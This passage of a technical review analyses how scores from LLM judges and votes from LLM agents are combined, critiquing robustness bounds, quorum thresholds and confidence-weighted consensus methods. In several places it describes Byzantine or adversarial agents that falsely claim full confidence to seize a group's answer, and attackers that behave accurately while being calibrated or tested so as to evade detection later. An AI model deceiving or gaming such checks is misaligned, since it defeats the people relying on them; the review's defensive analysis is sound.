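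where the effective number comes from the usual formula, with γ as the correlation.

Since β must be below one half, β² is below 1/4, and the expression is positive only if the effective number exceeds 4. The effective number cannot exceed 1/γ, so the correlation γ must be below 0.25. With a fault rate of 10 per cent, β must be below 0.4, so the effective number must exceed 6.25 and γ must be below 0.16.

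Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between their judges' good reports. Three such judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, and adding more would never raise that number to 2.3. For judges like these, the theorem gives no guarantee at any panel size. The paper says that the bound degenerates for panels of three, but a remark in its appendix still describes the bound as sufficient for them.

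The paper gives a more favourable example, with 10 to 30 judges and a correlation of 0.2, for which it states an effective number of 3.6 to 7. The correct range is 3.6 to 4.4, because

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 4.41.

The example sets β to 0.2, which would require an effective number above 25, far more than 4.4 or 7. If β is almost one half, the probability for 30 judges is positive but only about 9 per cent, and the error bound becomes very large as β approaches one half.

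#### A sharper bound, and a simpler one

The proof in the appendix arrives at the same constant as the theorem, but it gives away accuracy in two places. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which covers deviations in both directions, although only a shortage of good reports matters. It also reserves half of β for the random errors of individual judges. Using Cantelli's one-sided inequality and assigning nearly all of β to the shortage would raise the guaranteed probability to almost

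4β² × effective number / (1 + 4β² × effective number).

This is always positive, but with an effective number of 1.5 it stays below 60 per cent for every permitted β, and the drawback is a larger ρ.

Acharya and colleagues conclude that no argument of this type can give a tight guarantee with so few effective judges. A simple count does better than their theorem, without any assumption about correlation. Suppose tests against trusted scores show that each of three judges is within R of the truth on 95 per cent of answers. Then an average of 0.15 judges per answer are farther away than R, so two or more can be farther away on at most 0.15/2, or 7.5 per cent, of answers. On the rest, at least two judges are within R, and Minsker's bound puts the geometric median within 1.16R of the truth.

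R measures distance from the truth, so this guarantee also limits how far the panel's score can be from the truth. But it shows only that the panel is nearly as reliable as one of its members. A single judge is within R of the truth on 95 per cent of answers, and the panel is within 1.16R on at least 92.5 per cent. Any larger benefit depends on the judges failing on different answers.

### What the measured correlations mean

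Acharya and colleagues also report correlations between the judges' scores, which average 0.49 on HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. They put these correlations into the effective-number formula to justify panels of three, but their version of the formula requires the correlation between judges' errors for a given true score.

Scores also rise and fall together because some answers are better than others. If the true quality varies with variance Q, the shared error with variance S and each judge's own error with variance E, all independently, the correlation between two judges' scores is

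(Q + S) / (Q + S + E).

The correlation between judges' scores is 0.5 both when Q = 1, S = 0 and E = 1 and when Q = 0.2, S = 0.8 and E = 1. The judges share no error in the first case, but their errors have a correlation of 0.44 in the second. A score correlation of 0.49 is therefore compatible with either case.

The higher figure for UltraFeedback is ambiguous for the same reason. Acharya and colleagues link it to GPT-4 having supplied the reference scores, but the correlation between two judges' scores is calculated without the reference scores. The figure may be higher because the answers in UltraFeedback vary more in quality.

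The correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between good reports are better evidence of common failures, because the calculation compares each judge with the reference score. But two judges count as failing together even if one scores far too high and the other far too low, in which case their errors partly cancel. And if the reference score is wrong, accurate judges will all appear to fail at once. The released data contain about 28,000 sets of scores with reference scores, so other researchers can calculate the correlation between signed errors directly.

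Measurements on other tasks suggest that the shared part of the error is substantial. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, which classified pairs of sentences, the correlation between errors averaged 0.39. The panel was therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and its first five members provided 90 per cent of that number.

### Bias among working judges

In the contamination model, competent scores are correct on average. Acharya and colleagues' measurements on UltraFeedback do not support this assumption. The Claude models gave lower scores than the reference on all four attributes, by 0.5 to 0.8 points on truthfulness. Several smaller models, including Magistral Small, Gemma 4B and Nemotron 9B, gave higher scores than the reference by similar amounts. These differences are relative to GPT-4, which may have its own biases.

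The paper presents such biases as an example of contamination. But contamination affects only some of a judge's reports, and a judge whose scores are too high on average may score too high in nearly all of them. Treating this judge as faulty would mean setting its fault rate close to 1, and a panel with two judges like it would exceed the theorem's limit of one half.

The smallest panel in the experiments consists of Gemma 4B, Nemotron 9B and Ministral 8B, and two of the three are on the list of generous judges. If those two add 0.7 points to an answer worth 3 and the third scores it correctly, the scores are 3.7, 3.7 and 3.0, which gives a median of 3.7 and a mean of 3.47. On a panel with one generous, one strict and one accurate judge, the median and mean can both be near 3.0.

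The injected faults cannot reveal this problem because the researchers placed them independently and at random, so nothing in a question could trigger them across the whole panel. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their faults are synthetic and call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step. Until someone runs that test, the experiments support using the geometric median to protect against occasional wild scores from one judge in three, which is narrower than the paper's recommendation to make it the default.

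### Other rules for combining judges

Some evaluations already use the ordinary median. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot decide the result. If a judge comes from the same company as the model under test, the benchmark excludes it and averages the other two scores. This prevents possible favouritism but leaves the score unprotected against faults, since a panel of two cannot tolerate even one faulty judge.

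When most judges err in the same direction, a rule that sides with the minority can be better than a majority vote. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback that language models wrote for 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognized more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote therefore tends to approve bad feedback, and a median of the same verdicts gives the same result.

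The study's remedy was a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of 14 judges object. Suppose each judge detects invalid feedback with probability 0.25 and wrongly rejects valid feedback with probability 0.04, independently of the others. A majority vote then detects only 1 per cent of the invalid feedback, while the veto detects 48 per cent and wrongly rejects about 0.2 per cent of the valid feedback. The veto works because the judges miss invalid feedback far more often than they reject valid feedback. If they made both errors equally often, the veto would reject far too much valid feedback.

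AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of this work from the National University of Singapore, reports that majority voting reduced the largest error in estimates of the feedback's quality from 17.6 to 14.8 per cent, and the veto reduced it to 2.8 per cent. About 9.7 per cent of the judges' outputs were malformed or missing. These disrupted the majority vote but had little effect on the veto, which depends on the number of objections, not on how many judges answer.

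*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts a generated database query only if every judge approves it. An incorrect query then gets through only if all the judges miss the mistake, which is more likely if they share the same blind spots. But one judge that always objects, or a parser that records malformed output as an objection, can block every query.

Another approach is to estimate the dependence between judges and allow for it. *From Many Voices to One* describes CARE, which models influences that affect several judges at once, and reports reductions in aggregation error of up to 25 per cent. Kohli tested two methods that do not model such influences. One gives more weight to accurate judges, and the other, Dawid–Skene, infers each judge's pattern of errors from the votes. On one data set, the panel was right on 72 per cent of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error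 patterns would have been right on about 94 per cent. Across the data sets, neither method closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between actual and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

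## Votes and agreement among language-model agents

Language models, called agents in this setting, increasingly work in groups that must settle on one answer or action by voting, discussion, or both. Unlike judges that submit scores, agents usually report in text, so a program must decide which texts mean the same thing before it can count votes. Agents may also change their answers after reading one another's, which can make initially independent errors correlated.

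### Votes written as text

He and Yu describe two models that both grant read access to the same cloud storage. The two permissions mean the same thing, but one lists its fields in a different order and writes a single item as a list. A program that compares the raw text counts these as votes for different proposals, so a proposal that most models support may fail. Converting each text to a standard form first, for example by sorting the fields, avoids the problem.

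Treating different meanings as the same is more dangerous. Suppose a permission contains a wildcard, a symbol that matches any file name. One model may take it to cover subfolders, while another takes it to cover only the top level. The program then counts two votes for the same proposal, although the models have approved different things. He and Yu recommend either using a standard form that reflects how the system will apply the policy or giving every model the same policy-reading software. However, a bug in shared software could mislead all the models at once.

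### How discussion creates dependence

Suppose seven agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The majority is then right 96.7 per cent of the time. Now suppose one agent announces its answer first, and each of the other six adopts that answer with probability one half and otherwise keeps its own. Each agent is still right 80 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only 83.5 per cent of the time. The first agent's errors now have a correlation of 0.5 with those of each other agent, and the errors of any two of the other agents have a correlation of 0.25. By the effective-number formula, the seven votes are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones.

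Discussion also gives a faulty agent more power. If the first speaker always gives the wrong answer, the vote is right 90 per cent of the time without discussion but only 18 per cent with it. The guarantee for majority voting still applies to the final votes, but by then the faulty agent has changed some of the honest agents' votes.

The agents in this example copy answers regardless of whether they are correct. Real agents may adopt correct answers more readily than wrong ones, in which case discussion can raise accuracy, so only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

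### The honest quorum problem

He and Yu study systems in which models act as validators, checking proposed changes before a computer system carries them out. Each validator receives the same proposal and evidence, and returns a signed message that endorses the proposal, rejects it or abstains. The system carries out any change that has a certificate, which consists of at least q signed endorsements of the same proposal. The honest quorum problem arises when q validators follow the protocol and still endorse an invalid change, as in the earlier example of the software account that gained write access.

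Agreement protocols ensure that all parts of the system act on the same certificate, but they do not make the certified change valid. He and Yu also distinguish validity from safety, because a change can satisfy every stated rule and still do damage if the rules omit something important.

#### Why counting signatures is not enough

He and Yu prove that no rule can exclude invalid certificates if it considers only identities, signatures and votes. Any usable rule must accept some set of messages, such as seven signed endorsements from a panel of ten. Those seven validators may have correctly judged a valid proposal, but if honest validators can make any mistake, they may also send the same endorsements for an invalid one. The rule receives identical input in both cases, so it accepts both. Requiring more endorsements or giving some validators more weight in advance does not help, because even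 a unanimous panel can be wrong.

The result follows almost directly from the premise that honest validators can err in any way. It is useful in practice because it makes the designer state what else the system relies on. He and Yu list four options: a deterministic test of validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence that the proposal is valid, and a limit on how many honest validators endorse the same invalid proposal.

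A common cause, such as an ambiguous phrase in the policy, can make all copies of a model endorse the same invalid proposal. If a panel has enough copies to form a certificate by themselves, the probability of an invalid certificate is at least the probability of that cause, however many copies the operator adds. With seven copies, q = 5 and a common cause that occurs on 1 per cent of invalid proposals, the panel certifies at least 1 per cent of them. If each copy instead erred independently on 1 per cent of invalid proposals, the panel would certify about two in a billion.

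A family of copies that is too small to form a certificate alone can still form one if Byzantine validators add their signatures. With f such signatures, the family needs only q − f members. If q = 7 and f = 2, five members are enough, so the operator must limit each family to four. This limit is a simple case of the fail-prone sets described earlier.

#### Choosing the threshold

The limit on joint mistakes puts conditions on q. Let n be the number of validators and f the maximum number that can be Byzantine. Let e be the maximum number of honest validators that can endorse the same invalid proposal, and u the maximum number of honest validators whose votes can be unusable when the proposal is valid. Unusable votes include mistaken rejections, abstentions, late replies and texts that the program fails to match with the others.

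- An invalid proposal can collect at most f Byzantine endorsements and e honest ones. To stop it from getting a certificate, the threshold must satisfy **q > f + e**.
- Any two certificates have at least 2q − n signers in common. An honest validator never signs two conflicting proposals for the same decision, so conflicting certificates are impossible if the overlap contains more than f validators. This requires **2q > n + f**.
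- Byzantine validators may refuse to sign a valid proposal, and u honest votes may be unusable. To let the proposal pass anyway, the threshold must satisfy **q ≤ n − f − u**.

For n = 10, f = 2 and e = 3, the conditions are q > 5, q > 6 and q ≤ 8 − u. The smallest possible threshold is therefore 7, which allows at most one unusable honest vote. This threshold also works for e = 4. If e = 5, q must be 8 and every honest vote must be usable. If e = 6, no threshold works.

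He and Yu prove the same conditions in three separate theorems. They then combine them into two requirements on the size of the panel, apart from rounding:

n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u.

With e = u = 0, the stricter of these is the familiar limit n > 3f.

The condition that prevents conflicting certificates does not depend on e, the number of honest mistakes, because a mistaken validator still signs only once. Distinguishing mistaken validators from Byzantine ones therefore reduces the number of validators needed. The example needs ten, but it would need 3(f + e) + 1 = 16 if both kinds were counted as Byzantine.

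The condition on conflicting certificates is also unnecessary if one trusted program collects the votes and issues at most one certificate per decision. The panel of ten could then use q = 6 and tolerate two unusable votes.

#### Estimating e and u

In the theorems, e and u are limits that hold with high probability. The probability that more than e honest validators endorse an invalid proposal is at most δ, and the probability that more than u honest votes are unusable is at most ε. All the guarantees then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ − ε.

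He and Yu propose a way to estimate these limits but do not measure them. The operator would run the panel on proposals whose validity is known, count the false endorsements and unusable votes for each, and choose limits that the counts rarely exceed, with a margin for sampling error. The estimates would typically expire after 30 days, or sooner if a model, data source or tool changed.

The paper illustrates the method with invented numbers for seven validators, one of them Byzantine. For seven copies of one model, it assumes e = 5 and u = 2. The threshold would then have to be 7 to exclude invalid certificates but at most 4 to let valid proposals pass, so no threshold works. For a panel drawn from three model families, the paper assumes e = 2 and u = 1, which allows a threshold of q = 5. Because these values are assumed, the example is not evidence that mixing families reduces e.

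Measurements on other tasks suggest that e could be large. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 5.1 per cent of questions. If a panel of nine honest validators unanimously endorsed invalid proposals that often, e would be 9 for δ = 0.05, and no threshold could exclude invalid certificates.

The proposed estimate also differs from the definition of e for a whole class of tasks, which requires e to hold for every invalid proposal in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The sampling procedure instead estimates how often a randomly chosen proposal exceeds the limit. A small sample will probably miss a rare proposal that fools the entire panel, but He and Yu acknowledge that an attacker who can choose proposals may find it.

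An estimate made with clean evidence may also be too low, because a poisoned document, an outdated record of the system's state or a faulty tool can mislead validators from several developers at once.

### Agents that negotiate a number

Unaided agents often fail to reach agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, each agent sent the others a proposal and a short explanation, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

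The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another, yet only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without Byzantine agents succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 per cent of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3 per cent. Most failures were timeouts.

An ordinary program could solve this version of the task in one round by having every agent adopt the smallest number. The agents had all the information they needed to do this but were not told which method to use. When the instructions included a warning that Byzantine agents might be present, Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent of runs, and it took about twice as long.

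The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones and ran each setting 25 times. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. The group still rarely agreed on an invalid result, because the attackers mainly prevented it from finishing. The attackers used only one strategy and could not send different messages to different agents, so they were weaker than the traitors in the classical theory.

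In terms of the threshold conditions, the problem in these groups was a large u. The experiment provides no evidence about e, because the task had no correct number and the agents therefore could not make a shared error. It does show that agents built on the same base model do not automatically coordinate.

### Trusting the most confident agent

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use confidence to decide which agents the others should follow. Their method, CP-WBFT, works as follows:

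1. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent compares its confidence with that of the agents it is connected to, and adopts the answer of one that is more confident.
3. The system outputs the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

In one version, the agent states its own confidence. In the other, a small classifier uses the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while it writes) to estimate whether the answer is correct. This version requires access to those activations.

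The main tests used seven agents, six of them labelled Byzantine. These six were simply weaker models, and the paper lists no malicious instructions for them. The Byzantine agents used GPT-3.5-turbo when the seventh agent used GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3 when it used Llama 3.1. Each test had ten questions, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

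With the classifier and a fully connected network, the share of agents giving the right answer rose from 14.3 to 100 per cent on all three sets. The starting share is one in seven, as it would be if the strong agent were right on every question and the six weak agents were always wrong. The method succeeded because the classifier identified the strong agent as the most confident each time. When it does this, the number of weak agents hardly matters, and the result on mathematics and XSTest was the same with 14 weak agents out of 15.

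Stated confidence worked less well. In the fully connected network, the share of right answers rose from 70 to 90 per cent on mathematics but only from 25.7 to 30 per cent on XSTest. In a tree-shaped network, the share fell from 20 to 8.6 per cent on XSTest. The starting figure of 70 per cent means that the "Byzantine" agents answered at least 65 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly, since the one strong agent gave only a seventh of all answers.

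Zheng and colleagues write that their agents often tolerate more faults than the classical limit of fewer than one third. But that limit covers participants that lie, and these weak agents reported their confidence as instructed. If one agent falsely claims a confidence of 1.0 and all the others claim less, the rule selects its answer, so a single liar can control the output, just as a single arbitrary report can control the mean.

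All six weak agents in these tests were copies of one model running at a low temperature, so they tended to fail together. The researchers chose questions on which the strong model did not make the same mistake. The results therefore show that one good agent can prevail over a correlated majority if the system can recognize that agent, but the tests did not cover cases in which the strong model shares the error.

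#### Where the strong agent sits

In a pilot experiment without confidence weights, the pattern of communication strongly affected how much discussion improved accuracy. In a star network, one hub exchanges messages with all the other agents, which have no direct contact with one another. The share of right answers on XSTest rose from 34 to 94 per cent after discussion when the strong agent was at the hub, but only from 23 to 34 per cent when a weak agent was at the hub and the strong one was at the edge.

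An agent's influence can also depend on how a system merges answers. Berdoz and colleagues cite an experiment on mixtures of agents, in which models build on one another's answers. A single deceptive agent canceled the benefit of the mixture.

### Letting the receiver judge

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares CP-WBFT with the paper's own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), when one agent misreports its confidence. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that gave wrong answers with a claimed confidence of 1.0. For 100 problems from MATH, the strong model was GPT-4o-mini and the weak model was GPT-3.5-turbo. For 30 common-sense questions, they were GPT-5 and GPT-4o respectively. The table gives the results for fully connected groups.

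| Method | Task | Strong agents before discussion | Strong agents after discussion | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT | MATH | 81% | 50% | 43% |
| SAC | MATH | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| CP-WBFT | Common sense | 85% | 17% | 16.7% |
| SAC | Common sense | 83% | 82% | 83.3% |

Under CP-WBFT, discussion spread the adversary's errors to agents that had started with the right answer. On the common-sense questions, one adversary among seven agents reduced the accuracy of the strong agents by 68 percentage points. The sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

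SAC ignores the sender's claimed confidence. Each agent answers the question, scores its own answer between 0 and 1, and then repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Send the current answer to all connected agents.
2. Score every answer received, using its own model.
3. Consider the received answers that score lower than its own, and discard up to F of the lowest.
4. Write a new answer after reading the remaining ones and their scores.

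F is the largest number of unreliable agents that any reliable agent is connected to. Lee and colleagues count honest agents that give wrong answers as unreliable, so F = 3 in the experiment covers the adversary and the two weak agents. The method makes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, or 35 calls for seven agents and two rounds.

#### How connected the network must be

Discarding messages could cut the network into groups that no longer influence one another. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require a network that is (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least r connections outside its own group. When r = F + 1, that agent can discard up to F messages and still have at least one from outside its group.

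Seven fully connected agents form a 4-robust network. The smaller of any two groups with no members in common has at most three agents, so each of them is connected to at least four agents outside the group. This is just enough for F = 3. The paper also tested two networks with fewer connections, where SAC kept the group's accuracy at 79 per cent on MATH and at 73 to 77 per cent on common sense.

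#### What the filter guarantees

Lee and colleagues offer a proof that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The proof works for reliable agents but has a gap for weak ones. If a weak agent scores its own answer 0.1, a false answer 0.2 and all reliable answers 0.9, it keeps the false answer, because the filter removes only answers that score lower than the agent's own.

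The guarantee also depends on the scores, which come from the same model that may have produced the wrong answer. A model that is prone to an error may score the resulting wrong answer highly and discard the correct one. If more than F of an agent's neighbours make the same error, the theorem's condition no longer holds.

In the experiments, SAC mainly prevented damage. The weak agents improved by 2 to 13 points on all three networks and both tasks. The strong agents improved in only one of the six cases and lost up to 6 points in the others.

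The four strong agents used the same base model, which probably limited the benefit of combining them. If four agents are each right 81 per cent of the time and err independently, at least two are right on about 98 per cent of problems. The group's answer under SAC was right on 80 per cent, roughly the accuracy of one strong agent. Shared mistakes are a likely reason, although discussion may also have turned some right answers into wrong ones. The experiment did not separate these two effects, and because it included only one adversary, it did not test SAC against several coordinated ones.

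### Scoring answers without discussion

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system designed for open networks in which anyone may run an agent. The agents that answer, called workers, don't communicate, so discussion can't make their answers dependent. A separate group of evaluators scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains illogical reasoning. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' score vectors. It then selects the answer with the highest resulting score.

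DecentLLMs also removes the leader that many agreement protocols use. In those protocols, one agent proposes an answer and the others vote on it. If the leader is faulty, the group may have to start again with another. A mediocre proposal can also win because the voters have no alternative. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of how many agents were Byzantine. In a simulation of the worst case, where every faulty agent leads in turn, leader-based protocols took longer with each faulty leader.

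#### Accuracy

The workers were up to nine small open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and the evaluators were larger models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Qwen3 family. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park report 64 correct answers for a protocol in which two thirds must approve the leader's answer and 50 for one that needs a majority.

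Jo and Park did not run those two protocols. They assumed that each would accept an answer from a fixed position in the ranking, about a third of the way down for the two-thirds rule and about halfway down for the majority rule. The comparison therefore shows only that top-ranked answers were right more often than lower-ranked ones. The paper does not compare the system with asking one of the stronger evaluators to answer, a comparison that would show whether the small workers contribute anything.

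#### Faulty evaluators

Jo and Park tested DecentLLMs' resistance to faults on one question, using ten workers, eight honest evaluators and as many as seven Byzantine evaluators. The Byzantine worker's answer contained advertisements and altered numbers. The Byzantine evaluators gave it full marks and gave every other answer zero. DecentLLMs selected an honest worker's answer with six Byzantine evaluators, but selected the Byzantine answer with seven.

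Jo and Park attribute the failure to exceeding the geometric median's limit, but seven of 15 evaluators are still a minority, so the condition n > 2f holds. The guarantee is too weak to be useful because, with n − 2f = 1, the earlier bound allows the output to lie up to 16 times the average honest distance from the honest mean.

The ordinary median would have done better on this question. The eight honest evaluators gave the Byzantine answer at most 39 points out of 100 and gave each of the two best answers, both correct, at least 66. With seven false scores added, the median total score would be 39 for the Byzantine answer and 66 for each of those two.

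The geometric median probably failed because the false score vectors were identical while the honest ones were scattered. Every report pulls on the median with equal force, so the median stays at the position of seven identical reports unless the combined pull of the other eight exceeds that of the seven. This requires the eight to pull in nearly the same direction, but the reports of honest evaluators that disagree about the five criteria pull in different directions. Lee and colleagues make the related criticism that DecentLLMs is brittle when scores vary widely, and Jo and Park acknowledge the same danger.

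#### Honest evaluators that agree on a wrong answer

Neither kind of injected fault tests for shared error. The Byzantine evaluators colluded, but their scores did not depend on the question's difficulty, and the advertisements made the false answer easy for the honest evaluators to reject.

Honest evaluators made mistakes on the same question. With one Byzantine evaluator present, an honest worker's wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, which was 5.2 points below the winner and higher than two of the five correct answers. Five of the eight honest evaluators gave it 82 points or more, including models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Qwen3 family. If the three best workers had been absent, DecentLLMs would have chosen this answer even without a Byzantine worker.

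## Ways to reduce or correct for shared error

An operator who knows which models tend to fail together can give them less weight, count them as one, or leave some of them out. This helps when only part of the panel shares an error. If every model makes the same mistake, the operator needs evidence from outside the panel.

### Weighting by covariance

Suppose five honest reports have errors that average zero and have variance 1. The errors of three related models have correlation 0.9 with one another, and the other two models err independently. The variance of the plain mean is

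(5 + 6 × 0.9) / 25 = 0.416.

The three related reports nearly repeat one another, so each deserves less weight. To find the best weights, put the variances and covariances of the errors in a matrix Σ. Among all weights that add up to 1, the variance is smallest for those proportional to

Σ⁻¹**1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. Before scaling, each related report gets 1/(1 + 2 × 0.9) = 0.357 and each independent one gets 1. Dividing by their total, 3.07, gives weights of about 0.116 and 0.326, and the variance falls to 0.326.

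A cruder method does almost as well. If the operator averages the three related reports and then averages the result with the other two, the variance is also 0.326 to three decimal places. Knowing which models are related therefore matters much more here than knowing the exact correlation.

Covariance weighting can cancel a shared error completely. If one judge is always wrong by e and another by 2e, the best weights are 2 and −1, which cancel the errors. But if the second judge's error is really 3e, those weights leave an error of size e, no better than using the first judge alone. A panel of 20 models has 190 correlations to estimate, so mistakes of this kind are likely.

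The operator may not need trusted answers to find the weights. Suppose the true quality of the answers has variance Q and is independent of the judges' errors. Then every entry in the covariance matrix of the scores is larger by Q than the corresponding entry of Σ. Because the weights add up to 1, this adds Q to the variance of every weighted mean, so the best weights stay the same. An error that all the judges share equally also adds the same amount to every entry, so the operator can't distinguish it from Q. The operator can therefore use unlabelled scores to find which judges duplicate one another, but not to measure how accurate the combined score is.

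The rule is still linear, so one arbitrary report defeats it. Clipping scores to a range of 0 to 10 limits the damage. But an attacker that behaves like an accurate, independent model while the operator estimates Σ can then shift the output by up to 3.3 points, compared with 2 for the plain mean.

A weighted median sorts the reports and returns the one at which the running total of the weights reaches one half. Faulty reports therefore can't shift the result without limit if they hold less than half the total weight. In this panel, the weighted median withstands the failure of all three related models, whose combined weight is 0.35, but not the failure of both independent models, which an ordinary median of the five reports would withstand.

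### One report per model family

Another option is to combine the reports within each family and then take the median across families. In the panel with shared 7s, two related models and two attackers all reported 7, and the other three models reported 4.8, 5.0 and 5.3. Suppose those three come from different families. If the operator knows the attackers belong to the family that reported 7, the four 7s count once, and the median drops from 7 to 5.15. If the attackers pass as two new families, the median is 6.15. A third false family reporting 7 would bring the median back to 7.

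Merging reports by family weakens protection against scattered faults. Seven separate reports can tolerate three faulty ones, but four families can tolerate only one bad family, and a single attacker can control a family that has no other members. Bucketing, which groups reports at random, has a similar drawback. Merging can also reduce the influence of accurate models. If the models that reported 4.8, 5.0 and 5.3 were one family, they would count as a single 5.0 against a single 7, and the median would be 6.

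#### Verifying who belongs together

A developer's name is weak evidence of independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public text, fine-tune or distil models from common bases, and evaluate them on the same tests. (Distilling a model means training it to imitate another model's outputs.)

In He and Yu's scheme, each signed verdict carries a provenance record, and the system checks that the model version and the record match the configuration the operator tested. The signature proves who sent the record, but the sender may still have used a different model. An operator who runs the models can compare their weight files, which exposes exact copies but not distilled or further-trained versions.

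Operators can also use behaviour to group models. For example, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave nearly identical wrong answers, which is a reason to count the two as one family. This test needs questions with trusted answers, and an attacker can evade it by making different mistakes during testing.

A cautious operator can put all participants of unknown origin into one family. In the panel with shared 7s, the two attackers would then have one report between them, and the median would be 5.3 no matter how many more identities they created. But honest newcomers would have to share that one report with them.

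### Choosing a diverse panel

An operator can try to choose models that fail on different questions instead of correcting for related models. In the experiments, this seemed to help somewhat, provided the models were also accurate.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest. On average, a single program solved 88 per cent of problems completely, and a vote of five solved 91 per cent.

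The table shows the gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the versions failed independently. "Different" means the versions in a vote came from at least two models, languages or prompts.

| What varied | Three versions, same | Three versions, different | Five versions, same | Five versions, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
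| Prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. The experiment did not vary tools or search results. The independent baseline treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard, so part of the shortfall may come from hard tests rather than from similarities between models.

Different failures can also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them mistakenly relied on a grid's overall size and ignored its layout. Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures coincide more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. However, their score rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. Correcting for the number of tests removes most of the difference.

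#### Diversity against accuracy

No combination in this experiment beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97 per cent of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98 per cent. Votes among five programs from the same model were more reliable on average than mixed votes (94 against 91 per cent), because the strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests.

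*Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports a similar result for seven models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.285, which makes them equivalent to 2.6 independent models. Their most common answer was right on 88.6 per cent of questions, while the best model was right on 95.3 per cent. At least one model was right on 99.8 per cent. A selector trained to choose which model's answer to use was right on 96.2 per cent, which closed about a fifth of the gap between the best model's score and 99.8 per cent.

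Selecting models only for their differences can make a panel less accurate. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models err independently, the best panel consists of the most accurate ones. For correlated models, they propose adding one model at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most new information about the correct answer. The five-model panel chosen this way had an error of 16.3 per cent on medical statements, compared with 17.0 per cent for the five most accurate models. The error of a method that favoured accuracy but penalized overlapping verdicts levelled off at about 17.3 per cent. Early on, that method had picked two models that were 66 and 67 per cent accurate, although one that was 82 per cent accurate was available.

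The successful panel used models from four developers, but models from different developers can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors resembled those of a Gemma model more than those of a smaller Qwen model. Replacing a judge with a two-stage system, in which one group of models proposed verdicts and another model audited them, helped most when the system's errors differed most from the judge's. The gain was 10.0 points when error consistency with the judge was 0.34, and 3.0 points when it was 0.65. The useful difference in errors came from pairing a model that was reluctant to commit with a decisive one, rather than from mixing model families. The study compared only six arrangements, so the pattern is tentative.

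*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' results on 500 calculation problems, and suggests that combining the models could be more robust than using any one alone. By the effective-number formula, five models with correlations in that range are equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.0 independent ones, so there is only a little to gain from combining them.

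All these selection methods need labelled questions. An attacker can exploit this by answering those questions accurately and erring differently from the other participants, so that it looks like an ideal addition to the panel.

### Using predictions of others' answers

A correct minority sometimes knows why most people are wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this knowledge by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people give than the group predicted.

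For example, suppose we ask ten people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is larger and better known. Suppose everyone knows that for questions like this, 40 per cent of people say no when "no" is correct and 10 per cent say no when "yes" is correct. Suppose also that both answers seem equally likely at first.

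- Someone who leans towards "no" is then 80 per cent sure of it, and predicts that 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 per cent of people will say no.
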